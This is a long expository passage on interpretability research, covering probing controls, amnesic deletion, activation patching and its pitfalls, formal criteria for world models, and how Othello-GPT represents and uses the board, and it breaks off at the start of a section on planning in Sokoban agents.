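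Researchers can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by removing that information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a language network trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they used BERT's output layer to predict words from the remaining activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

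| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (fine-grained) | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The random control matters most for part of speech, which took 585 directions to delete. Deleting 585 random directions would have done almost half as much damage. For the start of a phrase, the probe did far better than the 59% it could get by always giving the more common answer, but deleting the property did no damage. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from deletion.

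These predictions are easier than BERT's usual task because the word itself was in the input. When the researchers hid the word, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, so BERT may use that information slightly. It may also have used it in layers before the deletion, which this kind of test does not cover.

### The probe may read a correlated variable

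A probe for one property can succeed by detecting a correlated property. Deleting a property from a model's representations to test whether the model uses it has the same weakness, because the deletion can remove the correlated property too. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the deleted labels back to BERT as extra input and retraining the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 92.7% when they restored part-of-speech labels but only to 73.8% when they restored grammatical dependency labels, so deleting the dependencies must have removed other useful information.

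A more direct remedy is to hold the suspected confounding variable fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with probes that predict whether an internal state from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe might merely detect how early a state comes. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on success labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers studied beat their controls, so they must have been detecting more than position. A chess study could control for move number and the number of remaining pieces in the same way, because many concepts vary with both.

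Researchers can't hold fixed every property that correlates with the one they are probing for, and they can test only for the ones they have thought of. This leaves some doubt about any result that rests on probing alone.

### A failed probe may mean the wrong question

A linear probe can also miss information that is fully present. Suppose a layer has two activations, *a* and *a* xor *b*. Together they determine *b*, but *b* is the exclusive-or of the two, so a linear probe for *b* fails. A linear probe for *a* xor *b* would succeed. Something similar happened with Othello-GPT, where linear probes did poorly when trained to predict "black" and "white" but worked well for "mine" and "yours".

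Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one, because a network cannot use information it does not have. That reasoning is correct, but a failed linear probe does not show that the information is absent. The later layers of most networks are nonlinear and could easily recover information that a linear probe misses. Before concluding that a network lacks some information, researchers should try other ways of expressing it and a more flexible probe, with a control task to guard against memorising.

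### What interventions add, and how they mislead

Deleting information shows only that the output gets worse. Replacing it allows a more specific prediction, for example that editing a disc will make one particular move legal. One common method, *activation patching*, copies some or all of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns which direction in the activations to copy, by training that direction until copying it produces the output that the hypothesis predicts.

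An intervention may create activations that no input would produce. For example, if a layer's two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin, copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that enough patching of single coordinates must produce such points unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three popular kinds of intervention, including DAS, moved language models' activations away from their natural distribution.

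Changing a network's activations to unnatural values may do no harm if the change lies in a direction that the later layers ignore, since it then does not affect the output. The danger is that unnatural activations can switch on a pathway that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give a minimal example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network turns an input *x* into three activations (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second would have one but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

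Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy from a run on 5 along the direction that mixes the first two activations equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch carries the difference between the two inputs from the first activation, which is unused, into the second, which is normally inactive. This makes the direction appear to encode *x*.

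Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2, a language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John gives milk to someone, the model should supply "Mary". The researchers used DAS on a layer that, according to earlier work, contributed little to this task. Copying the learned direction from a sentence with the names in the other order reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the entire layer strengthened it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. A direction learned at a different site, where the outputs of all earlier layers accumulate, kept most of its effect in the same test (127.5%, down from 140.7%), and the researchers accept it as genuine.

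Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test also rejects good directions. In the toy network, the third activation obviously carries the signal, but they find that its direction keeps only 20% of its effect after the part that cannot affect the output is removed. The misleading direction keeps 40%, and if the remainders are rescaled to unit length, both keep 100%. The test therefore fails to single out the misleading direction in the example built to illustrate it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels "good" and "misleading" are somewhat arbitrary in this example, because rotating the three activations can swap the two directions.

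Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the learned direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of GPT-2 share the job, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. Neither objection removes the contrast between the learned direction and the whole layer, but the two sides interpret it differently. Wu and colleagues see it as a fact about how the network distributes information rather than as an illusion.

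Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how copying part of a state can have more effect than copying all of it. For small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts add up to the effect of copying the whole state, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, the effects add up exactly. Copying the misleading direction raises the output by 4, and so does copying the third activation. Copying the remaining direction, which mixes the first two activations with opposite signs, lowers it by 4. Copying everything therefore raises the output by 4.

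A method that rewards larger effects will tend to select some parts of a model's state and leave out the parts that oppose them. When a small language model judged a movie review, copying in its whole final state from a run on another review changed the answer exactly as much as swapping the review. Copying only one direction learned by DAS changed the answer three times as much. In wider tests, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to match the effect of a full swap, and most of the excess disappeared. An unusually strong effect is therefore no extra evidence that researchers have found the right direction, and they should report the effect of copying the whole state alongside it.

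Researchers can't easily measure how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism, because nobody knows the right mechanism in a real network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", when distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. The distance between the altered activations and their nearest natural neighbours, an obvious warning sign, was worse than guessing at identifying these false successes on that task.

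A better test checks whether the effect survives when the network is rerun with the later units kept within their normal ranges. This test worked well unless the planted pathway acted through unusual combinations of individually normal values. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. On a grammar task in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for a form of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from the most likely directions. Ordinary interventions thus seem to be rarely misleading, as far as this test can detect.

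An intervention along a probe's direction, like the one in the first section's toy example, is less prone to this problem than DAS, because training fits the probe to labels such as the colour of a disc and doesn't reward any effect on the output. The intervention can still push the activations too far, so its size matters.

### Formal criteria for a world model

In their 2025 paper on definitions, Li and colleagues turn many of these checks into conditions. They start with a world *w*, which an observation function α turns into the network's input *x* = α(*w*). The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into activations *z*, and the second part, *f*₂, turns these into the output *y*. For Othello-GPT, *w* is a game in progress, *x* is the list of moves and *y* is the set of probabilities for the next move. The activations contain a world model *M*, such as the colours of the discs,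 if

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

where φ is the function that gives the true state of *M* and *g* is a probe. In other words, reading the activations gives the same result as looking at the world.

Without restrictions, almost anything would qualify, because one could choose any *g* and define *M* as its output. So *g* and φ must both come from classes of "simple" functions chosen in advance. *g* is usually required to be linear. φ may be allowed to be anything a person can readily understand, a standard the researchers admit is vague. Further conditions exclude other trivial cases.

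| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function of the input *x* gives *M* | Piece totals in AlphaZero, which are weighted sums of its input |
| Emergent | No simple function of the output *y* gives *M* | Content that the training target already supplies |
| Causal | Some varying aspect of the output is a function of *M* | Information that the later layers ignore |

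Finding a linear map of geography or social relations inside a language model does not show that the model worked the map out, as the "learned" condition requires. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain rough versions of such maps.

No linear function of *a* and *b* gives their exclusive-or, so the random layer in the exclusive-or example meets this condition when it should not. For cases where the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest also replacing *f*₁ with a random function and checking whether a simple probe still works. It would work on the random layer, so this control correctly rules the example out.

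A causal model is *complete* if it determines the whole output. Othello-GPT trained on random games could in principle have one, because the board and the player to move determine which moves are legal. Usually, *M* determines only one aspect of the output. For example, in a network trained to predict the text of product reviews, a single activation tracked whether the review was positive. Fixing its value changed the tone of the text that followed but could not determine each letter. A model is *local* if it works only for some states of the world.

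The causal condition is difficult to test. On ordinary inputs, *M* might match the output only because both depend on something else, so Li and colleagues recommend also testing activations that no input produces. Grant and colleagues worry about such activations. An experimenter has to change the activations enough to separate *M* from whatever normally varies with it, but not so much that the network behaves in ways it otherwise never would.

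Real networks satisfy the equations only approximately, and the criteria set no threshold for how close the approximation must be. A network may combine a partial world model with rules of thumb. The criteria also cover states and not the effects of actions, so a network from which a probe can accurately decode the current board could meet them and still be wrong about how moves change the board.

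### A checklist for the experiments that follow

1. **Controls:** Does the same kind of probe do clearly worse on the raw input, on an untrained network and on random labels?
2. **Training target:** Is the variable more than a restatement of what the network was trained to output?
3. **Companions:** Does the result hold when the likeliest correlated variable, such as move number, stays fixed?
4. **Use:** Does editing the activations change the output in the specific way predicted, and do random edits of the same size fail to do so?
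5. **Realism:** Are the edited activations close to ones that occur in play, and how does the effect compare with copying the whole state from another position?
6. **Failures:** If a probe failed, did the researchers try another way of describing the same information?

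## Board states decoded and edited in Othello-playing transformers

The AlphaZero evidence came almost entirely from probes. Li and colleagues used both probes and interventions on Othello-GPT from the start. They also released the trained network, so other researchers could probe, edit and analyze the same weights.

### Predicting legal moves

Othello-GPT is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. It keeps a list of 512 activations for each move in the game so far, and each of its eight layers adds to these lists in two stages. First, eight *attention heads* copy information from the lists of earlier moves into those of later ones. Then 2,048 *neurons* process each list separately and add their results to it. After the last layer, the model uses the latest move's list to predict the next move.

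Li and colleagues tested the network on games that were not in its training data, checking whether its top prediction for each move was legal. The top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% without training.

Although Othello has far too many games to memorise, the researchers tested for memorisation by training a new network on 20 million games, none of which began with C5. C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this excluded a quarter of the game tree. On sequences that had never occurred in its training, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.02% of the time. Some of the test boards may have arisen in training, because different sequences can lead to the same board. But the network receives only the moves, so it would need something like an internal representation of the board to recognise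 that two sequences lead to the same one.

### Decoding black, white and empty

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to classify it as black, white or empty. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones, which were small networks with one hidden layer. The table gives the lowest error rate across the eight layers.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
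|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes learned little beyond which squares hold a disc. About 47% of the squares in the data are filled, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. A probe that correctly identified which squares were filled but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong half as often, or about 23.5% of the time, and the best linear probe does only slightly better than that.

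The nonlinear probe succeeds on the trained network and fails on the untrained one, so it cannot be computing the whole board by itself from scrambled moves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that, in the original result, the probe still computed part of the board from information the trained network supplied.

### Editing one square

Li and colleagues next changed the board that the nonlinear probes found, one square at a time, to test whether the network uses it.

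1. They ran the network on the first part of a game, stopped after a chosen layer and read the board with the probes.
2. They picked a target board that differed in one square, for example with the disc on E6 black instead of white.
3. They measured how far the E6 probe was from answering "black". During the probe's own training, the gradient of this error had adjusted the probe's weights. Now the probe stayed fixed and the gradient adjusted the activations:

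   **x**′ = **x** − α ∂*L*(*p*(**x**), *B*′)/∂**x**,

   where **x** holds the activations for the latest move, *p*(**x**) is the probe's output, *B*′ is the target board, *L* is the error and α sets the size of the step.
4. They ran the next layer on the altered activations. This layer also draws on the lists for earlier moves, which the edit had not touched, so it partly undid the change. The researchers therefore repeated the edit after every remaining layer.
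5. They compared the final predictions with the legal moves on the target board.

If *N* moves are legal on the target board, the network's *N* most likely moves should be exactly those. The researchers counted the illegal moves on this list plus the legal moves missing from it, for 1,000 target boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Without an edit, the list averaged 2.68 errors for the reachable boards and 2.59 for the unreachable ones. Editing from the fourth layer onwards reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so a wrong list has at least two errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means that the list was exactly right for at least 94% of the reachable boards.

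Edits worked best when they began in the middle layers. The earliest layers did not yet encode the board reliably, and edits that began near the end left too few layers for the change to affect the predicted move.

The unreachable boards rule out memorization, because a network can't have stored which moves follow from a board that never occurs. The later layers must therefore work out legal moves from the states of squares. The edited activations may still have been unnatural, as with any intervention, and have worked through an abnormal pathway. But that pathway would have had to produce the right list of moves for many hundreds of different boards, which is much harder than shifting GPT-2's preference between "Mary" and "John". The baseline was no edit at all, so a comparison with random edits of the same size would have strengthened the evidence.

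Li and colleagues also used the edits to find which squares matter for a given move. They changed each disc in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's most probable move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, which fits its training on games between people trying to win.

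### Mine and yours

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda's write-up of a personal project, reported that a linear probe could decode the board after all. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then tested this more fully on the same network. Its probes labelled discs "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white", where "mine" means a disc of the player whose turn it is.

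The opening E3, D3, C4 from the first section shows the difference. After D3, the disc on D4 is white and Black is to move, so D4 is "yours". Black then plays C4 and turns D4 black, but D4 is still "yours" because White is now to move. The disc on E3 stays black but changes from "mine" to "yours".

If one activation is +1 when D4 is "mine" (held by the player to move) and −1 when it is "yours", a black disc there gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. No fixed weight on this activation can separate black from white across a whole game, because its sign also depends on whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can combine the activation with information about whose turn it is. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes presumably did this, which is far less work than computing a board.

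When pieces were labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes classified 90.9% of squares correctly after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. With black and white labels, linear probes reached 75.0% at best and nonlinear ones 98.7%. The player-relative labels also suit the game better, since the rules for a legal move are the same for both players once we know whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", because black and white are the obvious categories to a person watching the board but the network didn't need them to predict moves.

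The attention heads show how such a code could arise. Some heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves, so they switch between odd and even moves each turn. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found the same two types in an eight-layer network they trained themselves. In its third layer, nearly all attention followed one of these two patterns.

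### Two baselines that do not match

Li and colleagues report error rates for their probes, while Nanda and colleagues report accuracies, so their figures can't be compared directly. On an untrained network, linear probes in the first paper had error rates of 26.7% to 28.9%, which means they classified about 71% to 73% of squares correctly. In the second paper, they classified only 33.9% to 37% correctly.

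Neither paper explains this gap, and the change of labels cannot account for it, because a probe that always predicts "empty" is right for roughly half the squares under either labelling. Nanda and colleagues also report 61.8% accuracy for a baseline that uses no network and picks the most common state of each square at each point in the game. An accuracy of 35% is close to random choice among three labels, so the probe behind that figure probably never fitted the untrained network properly, though this is a guess. Li and colleagues' figure is the more credible control, though it uses the old labels. The linear probes on the trained network beat both controls by a wide margin.

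### Editing with a single vector

A linear probe makes editing simpler. For each label, the probe has a list of weights **w**, which is also a direction in the activations. To change a disc to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added that direction at each layer:

**x**′ = **x** + α**w**.

They scored the result as Li and colleagues had, and also tried erasing a disc that a player had already placed.

| Change to the board | Errors with no edit | Gradient method | Adding one vector |
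|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a disc over | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A single addition per layer therefore works at least as well as repeated gradient steps. This matters because the gradient method can search for any change that satisfies the probe, while the researchers fixed the direction of the addition in advance, using labelled boards.

The edit has to cover enough layers to work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is because information from before the edit survives in the running total that each layer adds to, or because later layers undo the edit. *MetaOthello* repeats the edit on networks trained on several variants of the game and reports that changing all eight layers has the strongest effect but may push the network further than necessary.

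### Which discs have just turned over

Linear directions also let the researchers trace where information comes from, because the activations at any layer are the sum of what earlier parts of the network have added. The network identifies empty squares in a simple way, using the first layer's attention heads. These heads copy the names of earlier moves into the activations for the latest move. The vector they add for a played square points almost directly away from that square's "empty" direction, with an average cosine of −0.862 (−1 would be exactly opposite). A probe separates empty from filled squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads act and 98.9% immediately after.

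A disc's colour is harder to track, and Nanda and colleagues unexpectedly found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move flipped. They scored a linear probe for "flipped" by F1 because most squares do not flip on any given move. F1 combines the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual flips it detects. The score rose from 74.8 after the first layer to 97.1 after the sixth.

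To test whether the network uses information about which discs have just flipped, researchers subtracted the "flipped" direction for one such disc from the network's activations. If the network then treats the disc as not having flipped, its predictions should fit the altered board. Errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but a weaker one than editing "mine" and "yours" directly.

A person following a game on a real board would flip discs after each move, working from the position the previous move left. Othello-GPT can't do this for a long game because it processes all moves in parallel within each layer and has only eight layers, while a game can last 60 moves. Nanda and colleagues therefore treat the flipped direction as a clue to how the network computes the board instead. The direction is also the closest thing in these experiments to part of a transition model, since it records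 what a move changed, but it covers only moves already in the list, not moves a player might consider.

### Legal moves before the board

If the network computes the board first and derives the legal moves from it, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues looked for the first layer where the probes got all 64 squares right. They also applied the network's output step to each layer's activations to find the first layer where the list of likely moves was completely right.

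In the first half of the game, the correct board usually appeared before the correct moves. From about move 30, the order was sometimes reversed, and this became more common towards the end. Requiring the whole board to be correct may have been too strict a test, because a move's legality depends on only a few squares. The researchers relaxed the requirement to 90% of the board and then to the smallest set of squares that made the legal moves playable, but the reversal remained.

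Late in the game, most empty squares are surrounded by discs and are more likely to be legal moves. A network could then do well with shortcuts, such as checking whether an empty square has the right kind of neighbours. Yet in positions after move 30, editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions as expected, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the network probably has several ways to find a legal move. A quick method may produce a first answer in the early layers, which the network then refines using the board. The probes also become less accurate late in the game. Either the network stops keeping a perfect board because it has shortcuts, or it learned the shortcuts because it could not keep the board accurate.

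### Where the board can be read and where it can be changed

Hazineh and colleagues compared how accurately the board could be decoded from each layer with how much that layer's board affected the predicted next move. Their linear probes were 90.8% accurate after the first layer and 99.5% accurate after the sixth, seventh and eighth. To measure the effect on predictions, they took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, and ran the network on the sequence ending in B. They then altered the activations at a single layer so that the probe would decode the board produced by A. If the network uses the board at that layer, its predictions should become more like those it would have made after A.

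Over 50 games, the predictions moved towards the substituted board mainly when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect, even though probes read the board there almost perfectly. The researchers suggest that the network has already used the board information by that point. Probe accuracy was highest at the last layer, so accuracy alone would have been misleading about where the network uses the board.

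Hazineh and colleagues' finding about late games seems to conflict with the successful late-game edits of Nanda and colleagues, but the methods differ enough to explain it. Nanda and colleagues changed one square across the layers, while Hazineh and colleagues changed every square affected by a move, but at only one layer. If the network has several routes to a legal move late in the game, an edit at one layer could easily miss some of them.

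In smaller networks, the gap between reading the board and changing predictions by editing it is even wider. A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from a one-layer network, but editing that board did not change the predictions as expected. Hazineh and colleagues infer that shallow networks hold the board without using it. However, the edit was almost certain to fail in a one-layer network. The only step after that layer is the output step, a weighted sum, and legality cannot be computed as a weighted sum of the states of the squares. The network must therefore work out the legal moves in the same layer that forms the readable board, so the edit comes too late. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the eight-layer network.

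### Is the board more than a set of separate squares?

The linear probes use 192 directions, one for each of three labels on 64 squares. They do not reveal whether the network has a general way to represent "yours" that applies to any square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that builds its answers from shared parts. It learns a vector **r** for each square and a vector **f** for each label, and scores how well label *c* fits square *s* by

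score(*s*, *c*) = **r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**_c,

where **B** is a matrix that the probe computes from the network's activations in the current position. The vectors stay the same for every game and only **B** changes.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. When the researchers plotted the square vectors, the rows and columns of the board appeared as smooth curves. The label vectors lay along two axes, one separating empty from filled and the other "mine" from "yours". Swapping one label vector for another and converting the change back into activations reduced prediction errors to almost zero, even when several squares were edited at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried many edit strengths for each test position, so the result shows that a suitable strength exists, but a single strength may not work everywhere.

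The evidence for shared structure is weaker than the probe's accuracy suggests. A probe with 64 numbers for each square and two for each label could imitate any 64 separate linear probes, and its directions matched theirs almost perfectly. Its accuracy can show shared structure only if the probe is compressed to fewer numbers per square, and the probe in the editing experiments still used 52. The row-and-column pattern is better evidence, because the training labels do not specify which squares are neighbours. But some of that pattern may come from the data, because neighbouring squares tend to fill and flip together. Li and colleagues saw a jumbled version of the grid even in probes trained on an untrained network.

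### A bag of heuristics

The editing experiments show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board state, but not how it computes that state. Othello's rule for flipping discs is short and the same everywhere on the board, but an interim analysis of individual neurons in 2024 found no sign that the network had learned it in that form. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

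Their clearest example, also described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, is a neuron in the second layer that fires when the last move was A4 and discs already stand on B4 and C4. It pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" on the internal board. This is a reasonable guess, because a move at the end of a row often captures the discs beside it. But the neuron ignores the colours of those discs, so it sometimes fires when it should not, and later layers have to correct the board. The rule does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

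Probes applied layer by layer show a similar pattern. The evidence for a given square often rises, falls and rises again over the first five layers, as one would expect if the model were summing the outputs of many unreliable rules.

The second half of the task, working out the legal moves from the board, also seems to consist of local rules. On an Othello board, 1,036 patterns of discs in a line can make a move legal. The 2024 analysis found 610 neurons that each recognised a group of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99. Such neurons in three of the later layers covered about three quarters of all patterns. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number. This is a useful shortcut because some moves, such as corners, are never legal in the first few turns and are more likely to be legal later.

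Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Switching off pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of their moves by 15%. These last-layer neurons seem to hold probabilities down, perhaps because a network trained on random games has to spread probability evenly over the legal moves.

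The follow-up study automated the search for rules. For each neuron, it fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly the neuron fires from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs that had just turned over. In the sixth layer, trees predicted 913 of 2,048 neurons with an *r*² above 0.7. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its accuracy fell much more when they deleted the neurons or fixed them at their average values, so the trees had captured most of what these neurons contribute.

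The researchers also ran a finer test of whether each rule governs the pattern it describes. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern applied (the targeted cases) with positions where only the second did (the controls). Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability dropped by an average of 0.062 in the targeted cases and 0.031 in the controls. The paper's summary describes the damage as roughly 5 to 10 times stronger in the targeted cases, which fits counts of severe drops but not this average. The move fell below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of the targeted cases and 0.76% of the controls.

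Both analyses leave much unexplained. More than half of the neurons in the sixth layer do not fit a short tree, and even switching off all the matching neurons seldom eliminated a legal move. A tree with only four questions may be too short to describe a long line of discs. The follow-up study also cites later work on a mechanism that passes changes of ownership from one move to the next, and this mechanism is not a rule about a few squares.

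### Can many local rules make up a board model?

The editing experiments are evidence that Othello-GPT has a model of the board, although the neuron evidence could be read as showing only a large set of correlations that happen to work. The network's rules for working out the board write to a common set of directions, and its rules for choosing moves read from them. When a researcher changes one of these directions, the predictions change as the rules of Othello require, even for boards that no game could produce. A network can have a world model, in the sense of information about the state that it uses, even if it computes that information inelegantly.

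It is harder to say whether the method should be called an algorithm. Commenters on the 2024 analysis pointed out that a transformer may have little choice but to compute the board from partial information. Which discs a move flips depends on who owned them before, and that depends on earlier flips. But if the transformer finishes computing the boards for earlier moves at a given layer, it can't use them to compute the current board at that same layer. Quick local guesses are one way to work with partial information.

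They also compared the network with ordinary software. A short program that checks legal moves in a loop runs a long series of local checks. If a chip performed all of those checks at once, an observer would see many separate detectors and no loop. On this view, the important question is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. The 1,036 patterns for legal moves have such a description because they are all instances of one rule. The A4 neuron fits less well because its rule leaves out the colours and applies at only one place.

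If the network applied one general rule, its accuracy shouldn't depend much on where on the board a pattern occurs. If it relies on separately learned rules, its rare mistakes should cluster in unusual positions that few rules cover. The 2024 researchers therefore proposed examining its errors. They also noted that Othello-GPT, with 25 million weights, may be much larger than its task needs, which leaves room for many special cases. A smaller network might have to learn more general rules.

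The evidence so far suggests that the network computes the board state in pieces and uses the whole board to predict the next move. There is much less evidence that it has a general model of how moves change the board. It contains many fragments of the flipping rule, each tied to particular squares, and nobody has shown that it can apply them to a move outside its input sequence.

### Seven model families compared

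Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, because probes can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a model arranges information overall. They trained models from seven families on Othello: GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello, especially when they had few games to learn from.

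The main experiment compared the models' activations. If two networks have learned the same thing in different internal codes, a simple transformation should convert one code into the other. Yuan and Søgaard ran two models on the same games, took the activations from their last layers and looked for a matrix *W* that minimised

‖*W F*₁ − *F*₂‖,

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ hold the activations of the two models. In the supervised version, the method knew which activations came from the same point in the same game, using 1,000 games as examples. In the unsupervised version, it did not. A second network tried to tell the converted activations of the first model from the real activations of the second, and training adjusted *W* until it could not. Both versions then refined the match. Researchers developed this technique for translating between languages without a dictionary.

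After the conversion, the average cosine similarity between the two models' activations ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%, depending on the pair of models, the data and the method. Yuan and Søgaard interpret this as convergence on a shared representation of the game, and as considerably stronger support for a board model than earlier studies gave. In their abstract, they refer to up to 99% accuracy in unsupervised grounding, but their results table lists cosine similarities, which don't measure accuracy, and the highest is 97.2%.

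The method does not support so strong a conclusion, because it compares the models with each other rather than with the true board. Two networks could have similar activations because both encode the latest move, the move number or the same predictions for the next move. Shared predictions should have the most influence in the last layer, where Hazineh and colleagues found that editing the board had no effect. The results table also lacks a comparison between untrained models, which would show how much similarity comes from the shared input alone. The scores are harder to interpret because the unsupervised method scored higher than the supervised one in 5 of the 14 comparisons, despite having less information.

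The models in the alignment experiment had also trained on only 20,000 games. Their top-ranked move was illegal 27% to 38% of the time on random games and 15% to 18% of the time on championship games. High similarity between these models therefore cannot mean that they share an accurate representation of the board, although they may share a partial one.

Yuan and Søgaard also examined the vectors the models learned for each square's name. In the examples they show from their two best models, the vector closest to that of the predicted move belonged to a neighbouring square. This suggests the models learned some of the board's geometry from the move lists. But neighbouring squares are often played close together in a game, so simple counts of which moves follow one another could produce the same result without any record of who owns which disc.

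## Plans decoded, edited and traced to the weights in Sokoban agents

A planner has to predict where its actions lead before it takes them. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT can do this. The most detailed evidence that a network can learn to do it from reward comes from agents that play Sokoban. Researchers have read planned routes from these agents' activations, edited the routes, and found some of the weights that build them.

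### The puzzle and the agent

A standard level has an 8 by 8 playing area with walls, four boxes and four targets. The agent moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount for every step, but no part of the reward specifies which routes to take.

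The DRC agent that Guez and colleagues designed has three recurrent layers. Each layer keeps 32 activations for every square of the board, and these carry over from one move to the next. The first activations from all the squares form a map of the board, the second activations form another, and so on. Researchers call each of these maps a *channel*.

The three layers run three times before every move, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer on the next pass. The layers use convolutions, as AlphaZero's chess network does, but a shortcut also sends averages and maximums over the whole board to every square. The agent Bush and colleagues trained with this design solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

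### More time to think

Guez and colleagues found that DRC agents solve more levels if they first have to stand still for a few steps. During these *thinking steps*, the board stays the same and the network makes more passes over it.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent and examined how extra thinking time changed its behavior. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. On the levels it solved only with these extra steps, the agent without them pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early, which earned an easy reward but blocked the rest of the level.

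The agent also makes time for itself. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, touches no box and returns to where it was. Each of these steps costs reward, so one would expect training to remove them. Taufeeque and colleagues collected 13,702 such cycles and tested whether they serve the same purpose as thinking steps:

- Most cycles began in the first five steps of a level. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early ones.
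- When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
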